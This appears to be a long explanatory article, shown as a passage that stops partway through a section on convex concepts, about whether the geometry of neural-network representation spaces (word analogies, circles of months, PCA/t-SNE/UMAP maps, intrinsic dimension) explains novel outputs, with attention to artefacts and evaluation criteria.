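# Can the Geometry of Learned Representations Explain Why Deep Networks Produce Novel Outputs?

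## Novel outputs, representation spaces and what would count as an explanation

A deep neural network is a computer program that gets its abilities from examples. Programmers choose the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the training data. Trained networks can also produce outputs that were not in that data. They answer questions nobody had asked before, draw new pictures, and occasionally find an idea that experts had missed. Reading the weights gives almost no hint of where these abilities come from.

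Many researchers hope that geometry can explain why a network's new outputs are so often sensible. Between input and output, a network computes long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Inputs with related meanings tend to have nearby points, and some concepts seem to correspond to directions or curves. Few people doubt that this arrangement exists, but it is much less clear whether it explains anything, because a description of it could be accurate without making the new outputs any less puzzling.

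### How an input becomes a point

A network works in layers. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about networks, writes a small one as three equations:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are the lists of numbers in between. In a typical layer, each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Suppose a layer with two units receives (2, 1). The first unit has weights 1 and 1, so its sum is 3, and the second has weights 1 and −3, so its sum is −1. If the function replaces negative numbers with zero, the layer's output is (3, 0). In this simple design the next layer receives only (3, 0), so anything the network later does with the input has to be based on those two numbers, which is a decent reason to study them.

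An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. A vector of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and a vector of 640 numbers is a point in a 640-dimensional space. Nobody can draw that space, but the school formulas for length and angle still work there. A layer's representation space is the space of all the activation vectors it could produce. Many papers call it the "latent space" or "embedding space".

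A network can only calculate with numbers, so a language network first looks up each word in a table that holds one vector per word, called the word's embedding. Training adjusts this table along with the other weights. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) restates the standard argument for why this helps with new sentences. Similar words get similar vectors, so training on one word also improves how the network handles words like it. If the training text includes a sentence about a cat sleeping on a sofa but never the same sentence about a kitten, the network can still treat the kitten sentence as likely, because the vector for "kitten" is close to the vector for "cat". This is the basic geometric account of generalisation (good performance on inputs that were not in the training data), and most more elaborate accounts build on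 it.

Some vocabulary. The distance between two points is the length of the straight line joining them. The direction of a vector is where its arrow points, whatever the arrow's length. Cosine similarity compares directions only:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The top line multiplies matching coordinates and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

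Activation vectors often lie on or near a manifold (a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of filling the space. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI systems, trained a small network to predict the next image of a simulated car rolling in a valley. The vectors for the images formed an open curve, ordered by the car's position. In language models, the vectors for the months of the year form a loop, with January next to December. A straight line from January to July cuts across the middle of the loop, where there is no month.

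### Word analogies and the linear idea

The best-known piece of this geometry fits in two dimensions. Put "man" at (1, 0), "woman" at (1, 1) and "king" at (3, 0). Going from "man" to "woman" means adding (0, 1). Then

king − man + woman = (3, 0) − (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1)

and if the step from "king" to "queen" is the same as the step from "man" to "woman", "queen" should lie at (3, 1). The toy example also shows how much hangs on the choice of measure. "Man" and "king" lie two units apart, yet their cosine similarity is exactly 1, because both arrows run along the same axis. Anyone who went by angle alone would take them for the same word.

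Mikolov and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on 320 million words of broadcast news, with vectors of 80 to 1,600 numbers. The computed point rarely matches a real word's vector exactly, so they took the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to it. The network had not been trained to do analogies, but this method correctly answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical questions of the type "good is to better as rough is to what?", while guessing would get a small fraction of one percent right.

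Published analogy scores overstated the method's accuracy, because researchers usually ruled out the three words in the question as answers. When Linzen (2016) allowed them in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the third question word ("king" in the example above) in 93% of cases.

Some regularity remains after that correction, and there is now a good theory of where it comes from. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, model each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not. They assume that each attribute affects a word's company independently of the others. The quantity to look at is M(i, j), the probability that words i and j occur together divided by what it would be if they occurred independently. Under the assumption, M is a product with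 one factor per attribute, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute:

log M(i, j) = Σₖ log P⁽ᵏ⁾(αᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾, αⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here αᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the value of attribute k for word i. Switching one attribute of a word, such as masculine to feminine, changes only one term, and the change is the same whether or not the word is royal. Vectors that reproduce this table therefore shift by the same amount from "man" to "woman" as from "king" to "queen". The theory also explains the odd earlier finding that the analogies survive when researchers delete every pairing of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart from the text. They survive because the rest of the vocabulary still carries the attribute. On a very small scale, this explains how training can fill in something missing from the data.

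The analogies suggested a bolder idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features of their input, such as gender, sentiment or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, as directions in a representation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that use the phrase, 447 of them from 2025. They distinguish a strong version, on which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, on which some features are. The strong version faces counterexamples such as the circles for months and weekdays, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for language models of the current type. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to test, because a success or failure in one network doesn't settle whether it holds in others.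 Lee and colleagues want each claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset, which seems right, though it replaces a general hypothesis with many narrower ones.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the same network function can be written in different coordinates. Their clearest case is attention, the step in which a language model computes how much one word bears on another by multiplying a "query" vector with a "key" vector. If the first coordinate of every query is made ten times larger and the first coordinate of every key ten times smaller, each product and every output stay the same, but the angles and distances between the queries change. A cosine similarity measured there therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The problem is local, since this rescaling does not change the vectors in the model's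 main stream of computation, but a geometric claim still needs a reason why angles and distances matter at the place where a researcher measured them.

### What "new" can mean

A novel output is one absent from the training data. This definition covers several achievements, and an explanation of one may be irrelevant to the others.

The most modest kind of novel output is a correct answer to an unseen input. A network that has learned to add may return 83 for 47 + 36 even though that sum was not in its training examples. The achievement is the correct answer, since 83 itself is an ordinary number. A second kind is an output unlike any training example, such as a picture that resembles none in the training set. This kind of novelty is easy to achieve, since a screen of random dots would also qualify, so somebody has to judge whether the result is any good. The rarest kind is an idea that is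 new to people, such as move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which startled professional players.

Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, calls a person's idea P-creative if it is valuable and new to that person, and H-creative if it is also new in history. The closest equivalent of P-creativity in a network is a good output that is absent from its training data. A network could produce such outputs without ever generating anything that people did not already know.

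Boden also sorted creativity by how it happens. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system. Exploratory creativity finds things that an accepted style allows but nobody had made yet. Boden's example is AARON, Harold Cohen's drawing program, which produced thousands of new drawings in a given style. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style itself. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out rings. Kekulé dropped that assumption and proposed a ring for benzene, which opened up a branch of chemistry.

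In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden also argues that people value a combination only if some intelligible path connects its parts, and compares random pairing to shaking marbles in a bag. In 2009 Boden thought this made combinational creativity the hardest of the three kinds for computers, because they lacked an adult's stock of knowledge. Language models have changed that, as Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues show in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*. They asked 35 models and 75 people to find associations, analogies and blends between unrelated things, and nearly every model scored higher than the people. They also distinguish this ability from compositional generalisation, the correct handling of known parts in a new arrangement, because a creative combination has no predetermined correct answer.

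Boden's "conceptual spaces" contain only what the rules of a style permit, whereas a representation space, as researchers usually handle it, includes any list of numbers of the right length, and many such lists produce rubbish. Goodfire's researchers saw this with their car, when the network's image became incoherent along the straight line between two good points. So moving to a point where no training example lies is not the same as exploration in Boden's sense, and it is no evidence of creativity until someone has looked at the output.

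### Four tests

Philosophers of science have two ideas that help in judging whether a piece of geometry explains a new output. On the mechanistic view, to explain something is to find the parts whose organised activities are responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports roughly this definition as common ground. On the interventionist view, which James Woodward developed in work such as *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), one thing causes another, roughly, if changing the first would change the second. The views are compatible, but the mechanistic one requires more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out, a clinical trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how it works.

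Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, has adopted both ideas. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, say it aims to find components whose activations cause particular behaviours. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that researchers trying to reverse-engineer networks took on these causal commitments implicitly. Standards are still loose, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two teams that published convincing but contradictory accounts of the same network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that every network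 has one true breakdown into parts, and would judge a proposed breakdown by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Four tests follow fairly naturally from this work.

An account of novelty can be tested by whether it predicts which new outputs appear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid only if it yields predictions that could fail. "Queen lies near (3, 1)" meets this standard, but "the network explores its latent space" does not, because it fits a masterpiece and a smear of grey equally well.

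An intervention tests whether changing the structure changes the output as expected. In the notation above, a researcher might set one number in H₂ to zero and recompute Y. Goodfire's researchers pushed an activation vector along their curve, and the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. A failed test can be just as informative. Wyse (2019), in *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks*, describes a method that repaints a photograph in the style of a painting by matching activations inside an object-recognition network. Two groups later found that random, untrained weights gave similarly convincing results. The method's success therefore depended mostly on something other than what the network had learned, which undermined the obvious explanation that training had taught it to separate content from style.

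Even a successful intervention doesn't settle what a representation means. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction, from its content, which is what it stands for. A direction that turns "king" into "queen" might stand for femininity or just for the kind of word that "she" tends to follow.

To pass the contrast test, an account must explain why the network produces something new and sensible instead of a copy or nonsense. This is the easiest test to overlook when explaining novelty. It matters for diffusion models, a common type of image generator, because a mathematical proof shows that a perfectly trained one would only copy its training images. On one philosophical account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Michael Strevens, an explanation includes only the causes that made a difference to whether the event happened.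 By that standard, a smooth manifold found both in networks that copy and in networks that do not cannot explain the difference.

An explanation has reach if it holds beyond the cases it was fitted to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare checking for this to testing a model on data held back from training. Word analogies show why reach matters. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test but under 30% on a larger one.

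The theory of Korchinski and colleagues does rather well on these tests for such a simple model. It predicts which word should complete an analogy and what should happen when someone deletes word pairs from the text, and it explains why the missing word comes out right. Its weak point is that it covers only embeddings built from counts of which words occur together, with one fixed vector per word, while a modern language model computes a new vector for a word each time the surrounding text changes.

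## Maps of representation spaces and what they distort

Each activation vector in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 numbers. To see how a set of these vectors is arranged, researchers draw a map in which each vector is a dot and nearby dots are supposed to represent nearby vectors. Many claims about shapes inside networks started with someone looking at one of these maps, so it matters what the maps leave out.

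No map of this kind can be fully accurate. Three points on a page can all be one unit apart, as the corners of a triangle, but a fourth point one unit from each of them has to sit off the page. Each further point needs another dimension, so a thousand equidistant points need 999. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that real data have this problem because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar.

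A weaker requirement, for instance, is that neighbours stay close and everything else stays further away. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that, for a typical pattern of neighbours, even this takes a number of dimensions that grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Two dimensions are too few for most large datasets, so every method preserves some properties and loses others.

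### Three ways to draw the map

Principal component analysis (PCA) produces something like a shadow. It subtracts the average vector x̄ from every vector xᵢ and then finds the direction u along which the points are most spread out:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ (u · (xᵢ − x̄))², where ‖u‖ = 1

In principal component analysis (PCA), the first component is the direction in which the data spread out most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and later components follow the same rule. A PCA map plots the first two or three. It keeps more of the variance (the average squared distance from the centre) than any other flat projection, but that can still be a small share of the total. De Bodt's team mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two components held 6.6% of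 the variance, and the map was a blur. Dots that overlap on such a map may be far apart along the components it leaves out. PCA has few settings, but the result depends on the units of measurement. Switching one measurement from metres to millimetres multiplies its spread by a thousand, and it may then dominate the first component.

The method called t-SNE gives up on distances and concentrates on neighbours. It first turns the distances from each point i into probabilities, which are high for close neighbours:

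p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points except i. The width σᵢ differs from point to point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses that number, known as the perplexity. Averaging p(j|i) and p(i|j) and dividing by n gives one value Pᵢⱼ per pair. The algorithm computes similar values Qᵢⱼ from the dots on the page, this time in proportion to 1/(1 + distance²), and shifts the dots to make the following sum small:

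Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

The sum is large when close neighbours, with a high P, end up far apart on the page, with a low Q. Placing two points that are not neighbours side by side adds much less to the sum.

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced, works in a similar spirit. It gives each pair of points a connection strength vᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, based on each point's nearest neighbours, and computes a matching strength wᵢⱼ from the dots. In the notation of *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022), it then minimises

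Σ [ vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ) / (1 − wᵢⱼ)) ]

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. The settings that change the map most are n_neighbors, the number of neighbours counted for each point, and min_dist, which controls how tightly the dots can pack. The pull is stronger than in t-SNE, so UMAP's clusters look more compact and more separate. Both methods start from an initial layout of the dots, and a different initial layout can produce a different map.

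UMAP and t-SNE both did far better than PCA on the Wikipedia paragraphs. UMAP drew large islands for topics such as video games and mathematics, and t-SNE split the topic of world countries into small islands for single countries. De Bodt and colleagues warn that the gaps between islands do not indicate how far apart the topics are in the original space. They also found that both methods can hide gradual change. In data from growing brain tissue, where cells develop continuously, the two methods mostly showed separate clusters. This is one reason to prefer PCA when looking for curves.

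### Months in a circle, years along a curve

Researchers have found many orderly shapes in language models. Besides the loops of months and weekdays, Goodfire lists smooth curves for historical years. The company found one curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire".

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove where the circle of months comes from, at least in simple models. They start from the same table as the theory of word analogies. Each entry, log M(i, j), measures how much more often words i and j occur together than chance would predict. They also assume that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so March and May have the same entry as October and December.

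Number the months from 1 to 12, and let c(d) be the entry for two months that are d months apart, going round the year the shorter way. Each row of the 12-by-12 table is then the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. Now multiply it by a list of twelve numbers that forms one wave over the year, cos(30k°) for month k. For month j the result is

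Σ c(d) cos(30(j − d)°) = cos(30j°) Σ c(d) cos(30d°) + sin(30j°) Σ c(d) sin(30d°)

with d running over the twelve possible shifts. The last sum is zero, because a shift forwards and an equal shift backwards have the same c but opposite sines. What remains is the original wave times a fixed number, λ₁ = Σ c(d) cos(30d°). A list that a table only rescales is an eigenvector of the table, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The sine wave sin(30k°) is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ₁, and so are faster waves, each with an eigenvalue of its own.

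The link to the network comes from training. If the vectors are long enough, training on word pairs gives embeddings whose dot products reproduce the table. PCA of the twelve months then returns the table's eigenvectors, largest eigenvalue first, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. When the yearly waves come first, month k lies at

√(λ₁/6) × (cos 30k°, sin 30k°)

which is a circle with the months 30 degrees apart.

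The yearly wave can be dominant, as a made-up example shows. Suppose c(d) = 6 − d, so that the entry falls steadily from 6 for a month with itself to 0 for months half a year apart. Then λ₁ is about 14.9, and the next largest eigenvalue of any wave is 2. (A constant list has a larger eigenvalue, but PCA removes it by subtracting the average.) The first two components hold about 83% of the variance. If c were the same at every interval, λ₁ would be zero and there would be no circle. The circle therefore requires nearby months to occur together more often than distant ones, as well as the symmetry.

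Karkada and colleagues checked this on 2.72 billion words of the English Wikipedia. The entries did depend mainly on the interval, and fell off roughly exponentially as it grew. For exponential decay, the theory also gives the size of each wave, √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)), where σ describes how far the association reaches and kₙ is the wave's frequency. Faster waves are smaller, so they show up only in the later components. In a three-dimensional plot of the months, twice-yearly waves bend the circle into a saddle.

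The predicted shapes agreed well with the Wikipedia embeddings and with activation vectors from Gemma, recorded as it processed phrases such as "The month of the year is April". For the years 1700 to 2020, which don't wrap around, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples, and both models had one. The curve from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has an unusual number of articles, so the theory fails where its assumption fails. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. "May" needed special treatment because it is a verb as well as a month. The researchers left it out when computing the axes for the Wikipedia embeddings. In Gemma, a sentence that made the meaning clear brought it close to the circle.

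### Pairs that never occur together

Their most interesting experiment removed the evidence that seemed to produce the circle. The team set the table's whole 12-by-12 block of month pairs to zero, the value that chance would predict. The paper's summary describes this as deleting every sentence in which two months occur together. The team then computed new embeddings of 1,000 numbers each from the edited 25,000-word table. The months still formed a circle in the right order (again with "May" left out of the axes), and their dot products were close to the erased entries.

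As with the word analogies, the rest of the vocabulary still carried the information. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" more often with "August". Thousands of such words carry traces of the season, and the edit changed only 144 entries. In the theory, the eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows with the number of seasonal words, so blanking a block of fixed size matters less as the vocabulary grows. The team also tried a vocabulary of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, with the month block still blank, and the circle came back. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

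Compression also helps the embeddings relate two months without direct evidence about the pair. In the theory, vectors with as many numbers as there are words in the vocabulary would reproduce the table exactly, including the hole. Vectors of 1,000 numbers can keep only the strongest patterns. The yearly wave is one of them because so many words support it, and restoring that wave fills the hole.

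Filling in similarities between words is far from producing a new sentence or idea. Like the analogy theory, the experiment covers only embeddings with one fixed vector per word. For Gemma, the evidence is that the shapes match. The study did not include training a large model on text without the month pairs to see whether the circle would still appear.

### False clusters and phantom waves

Biologists use t-SNE and UMAP to plot cells by the activity of their genes, and they have argued fiercely about whether to trust the resulting maps. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) told them to stop relying on these maps. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original data. On average, the two sets shared less than 30% of their combined members. Changing the neighbour setting from 5 to 50 could make a population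 of cells seem present in one group of embryos and absent from another. UMAP also did badly on a flat sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll, a test where the right answer is known. With some settings, it split the sheet into separate pieces.

A network was trained to arrange cells in any chosen outline while roughly preserving distances. Its elephant-shaped map scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on two measures of accuracy. The obvious conclusion was that the usual maps are just as arbitrary.

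Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP were never meant to preserve. They checked instead whether neighbours on the map were cells of the same type. This was true more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% for the elephant. They seem right about the elephant, but their figures also confirm part of the complaint, since t-SNE and UMAP kept only between 15% and 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours. Both sides agree that nobody should measure distances on these maps, but they disagree about whether the maps are good for finding ideas to test. Lause and colleagues think they are.

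A group can look more distinct on a t-SNE map than it is in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves p(j|i) unchanged. The numerator and every term in the denominator gain the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels, so t-SNE draws the same map. With a large enough C, all the points become almost equidistant and the groups almost vanish from the data, but the map still shows them as separate as before.

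Bergam and colleagues built an impostor dataset for a real set of 2,638 cells, and its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original. Each point's neighbours were also in the same order, so the clusters reflect something real, but the differences in distance behind them can be tiny. Starting from 200 equidistant points, they got very different maps by changing the squared distances by about one percent. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, so a very unusual output may end up inside an ordinary cluster, where someone looking for novelty could miss it.

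PCA has a different weakness, and it bears directly on circles and curves. In a commentary on Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain that PCA produces wave-like components from data that are merely smooth, or that contain one signal shifted in time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple case. Suppose many brain cells respond with the same single bump of activity z(t), each a little earlier or later. For a small shift τ,

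z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τ z′(t)

Every response is then roughly a mixture of the bump and its slope. The slope is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so it looks like one cycle of a wave. Later components have more wiggles. Plotting the components against each other can produce elegant curves, even though nothing in the data repeats.

The theory of the months rests on closely related mathematics, and the same wave pattern appears well outside language. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives waves as the principal components of physical systems on a regular grid when shifting the whole grid makes no difference. PCA returns waves for a very broad class of data, so finding them in a language model is weak evidence of anything specific to language models.

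The curve of years is easy to over-interpret. In the theory, its second component is a cosine centred on the middle of the period, so the first and last years get the same value and the curve bends like a horseshoe. The bend is a real feature of the vectors, but it does not mean that 2020 resembles 1700. It arises because years that are far enough apart occur together at about the same low rate, whether the gap is one century or three. Their vectors are therefore about equally far apart, which would be impossible if the years lay along a straight line.

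### Telling a shape from an artefact

The eigenvalues are a good first check on whether a circle is real. In a true cycle, the sine and cosine waves have the same eigenvalue, so the first two components should hold about equal variance and the ends should meet. An open line gives two waves with different frequencies and unequal variance. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend persistent homology, which can confirm a loop in the original space without any map. It grows a ball around every point and records when the balls join into a ring and when they fill the hole. A ring that lasts over a wide range of ball sizes is unlikely to be an accident.

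A comparison set is often more convincing. Shinn's result suggests running the same analysis on artificial data that are just as smooth but have no cycle. If the circle appears there too, it is weak evidence of a cycle in the real data. Number words served as a similar comparison for Karkada and colleagues, showing that not just any helper words would put the months in order. Chari and Pachter show how misleading a map can be without such a check. When they used a UMAP map fitted to real cells to place evenly scattered artificial points, the points took on a structure like that of the cells.

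A pattern in a map may also have a mundane cause, such as how the language model splits text into pieces called tokens. When Karkada and colleagues mapped the US states in Gemma, the strongest component mainly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. They dropped it, and the next components varied smoothly across the country, as their theory predicts. Gemma also gave similar vectors to 1735, 1835 and 1935, because it processes digits one at a time. Colouring the dots by properties such as the number of tokens is a quick way to find out what a map shows.

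The safest way to check clusters on a map is to measure their separation in the original vectors and to redraw the map with different settings and starting layouts. If the map itself is the evidence, researchers should report how many neighbours it preserves or, for PCA, how much variance. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes software that draws the distortion onto the map.

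If a circle of months passes all of these checks, it shows that the network has kept a regularity of its training data, but not that the network uses it. Many language models can work out which month comes five months after November, but the circle may not be involved. The Wikipedia embeddings contain the circle too, and they are only a table of numbers that can't answer questions. In a language model, the circle might be necessary for the answer, or it might be a leftover of the text that later layers don't use. Testing this requires moving the vectors and checking whether the output changes, as Modell (2026) did in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* with a curve of years in the language model Llama 2-7b.

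## Measurements of dimension, distance and position

Researchers can measure activation vectors directly, without first flattening them into a two-dimensional map. They usually measure how many dimensions the vectors occupy, how far apart they are, and whether a new vector lies among the old ones. Several of these measurements depend on which of many equivalent coordinate systems training happened to produce, so they are less objective than they look.

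### Counting dimensions with two neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates that can locate a point within it. A thread wound through a room has intrinsic dimension 1, because the distance along the thread is enough to locate a point on it, and a crumpled sheet has intrinsic dimension 2. If the activations of a layer with thousands of units had a low intrinsic dimension, that might help explain how a network gives correct answers to unseen inputs. A few thousand examples can cover a sheet densely but can't come close to covering a space of 1,000 dimensions.

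The method most often applied to networks comes from Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It needs only two distances for each point, r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest. Picture a ball around the point that just reaches the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is somewhere inside, and if the points are spread evenly, every place inside is equally likely. A ball with half the radius holds half of a line, a quarter of a disc and 1/2ᵈ of a d-dimensional volume. The chance that the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ is greater than some number m is therefore m⁻ᵈ, however densely the points are packed. If F(μ) is the share of points with a ratio of at most μ, then

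F(μ) = 1 − μ⁻ᵈ, so d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ

The algorithm sorts the ratios, plots −log(1 − F) against log μ and fits a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the estimated dimension. A shortcut in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) uses only the median ratio, where F = 0.5 and d = log 2 / log μ. The median ratio is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a sheet and 1.035 in 20 dimensions, so high estimates depend on very small differences in this ratio.

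The method estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet. It did worse on a 20-dimensional dataset with many outliers, estimating about 6. After Facco and colleagues dropped the 10% of points with the largest ratios, the estimate rose to about 22.

The estimated dimension also depends on scale. Facco and colleagues took a flat sheet and added a little noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points the estimate was 2, but with many more points the neighbours were so close together that the noise mattered, and the estimate rose. They recommend repeating the calculation on random subsets and looking for a range of subset sizes over which the estimate is stable. The result is the number of directions in which the data vary noticeably at that scale.

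### Low dimension and good classification

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied this estimator to 14 well-known image classifiers. In the last hidden layer, where vectors had between 512 and 4,096 numbers, they estimated dimensions of about 12 to 25. Networks with lower dimensions on training images tended to have lower error rates on test images, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two.

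They also trained a small network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels. It learned every training label, which it could do only by memorising, and the dimension grew in the later layers instead of shrinking. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) describes a similar result by Ma and colleagues, who trained networks on partly wrong labels. The dimension of the final layer first fell and then rose as the networks began to fit the wrong labels. This is promising for the contrast test because the measurement separates networks that memorise from those that generalise. It isn't fully reliable, though, since Ansuini and colleagues also saw the dimension rise gradually during normal training without much overfitting.

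The direction of causation is harder to establish. A low dimension might make a network accurate, or learning to classify well might pull images of the same class together and lower the dimension as a side effect. Ansuini and colleagues did not test this by changing the dimension directly. The task probably also affects the dimension, since ten yes-or-no distinctions are enough to separate about 1,000 categories, and the estimates for the output layer were often around ten.

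Another of their experiments shows how easily the estimated dimension can change. They brightened each digit image by a random amount, the same for every pixel, which stretches the dataset along one direction. The estimate fell from about 13 to about 3, although the digits were as varied as before and a network trained on them still classified about 98% correctly. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which multiplying a single coordinate by a large enough factor reduces the measured dimension of any manifold to one.

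### What the estimates track in language models

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimated the dimension of the activations in six small language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, using about 1,800 activation vectors per layer. The estimates rose through the early layers, peaked at 19.2 to 22.1, depending on the model, and fell towards the last layer. The vectors had 768 to 2,048 dimensions, so the peaks were 1% to 3% of the total. A related estimator that uses more neighbours gave peaks of 23 to 30.

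A measured dimension of about 20 does not show that these models keep track of about 20 independent things. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the measured rise in the early layers cannot be a rise in true dimension. The layers of most networks can stretch distances only up to some fixed factor, and a function with that limit can preserve or lower the true dimension but can't raise it. It can't turn a curve into a surface, for example. For a language model, the true dimension is, strictly speaking, zero in every layer, because texts made from a finite vocabulary give separate points, not a continuous surface.

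However, the proof concerns ever smaller distances, while the estimates are made at a practical scale, where they can rise even if the true dimension stays the same. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a ribbon 100 units long and a hundredth of a unit wide. The estimator will return about 1, because the width is negligible compared with the gaps between points. If a layer makes the ribbon 1,000 times wider, the estimate becomes about 2. The ribbon was two-dimensional all along, and the estimate rose because the layer changed how the variation is divided among directions.

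Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts through three models with about 7 to 8 billion weights each. In the early layers, the distances to near and slightly farther neighbours grew by similar amounts, so the ratios between them moved towards 1 and the dimension estimates rose. The estimates rose and fell with a measure of how evenly the variance is spread across directions. An earlier result fits less well with this pattern. Ansuini and colleagues counted the principal components needed for 90% of the variance and found much the same profile in trained and untrained networks, although the two-neighbour dimension estimates were very different. The mismatch may arise because the two studies summarise variance in different ways.

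Two of Mabrok's figures are probably the most informative about novelty. GPT-2 XL has twelve times as many weights as the smallest GPT-2 and predicts text better, yet its peak dimension is 20.2, compared with 19.2 for the smaller model. Peak dimension therefore changes little with whatever makes the larger model better at continuing unfamiliar text.

### Convex concepts

Other researchers study the region of the space that belongs to one concept. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts form convex regions in people's mental spaces, which means that everything on the straight line between two cats is also a cat. Convexity would let people learn a concept from few examples, because someone who knew two cats could classify everything between them as a cat. It would also help people combine concepts, because the overlap of two convex regions is always convex. Someone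 who knew "striped" and "cat" would have a convex region for "striped cat" without having seen one.

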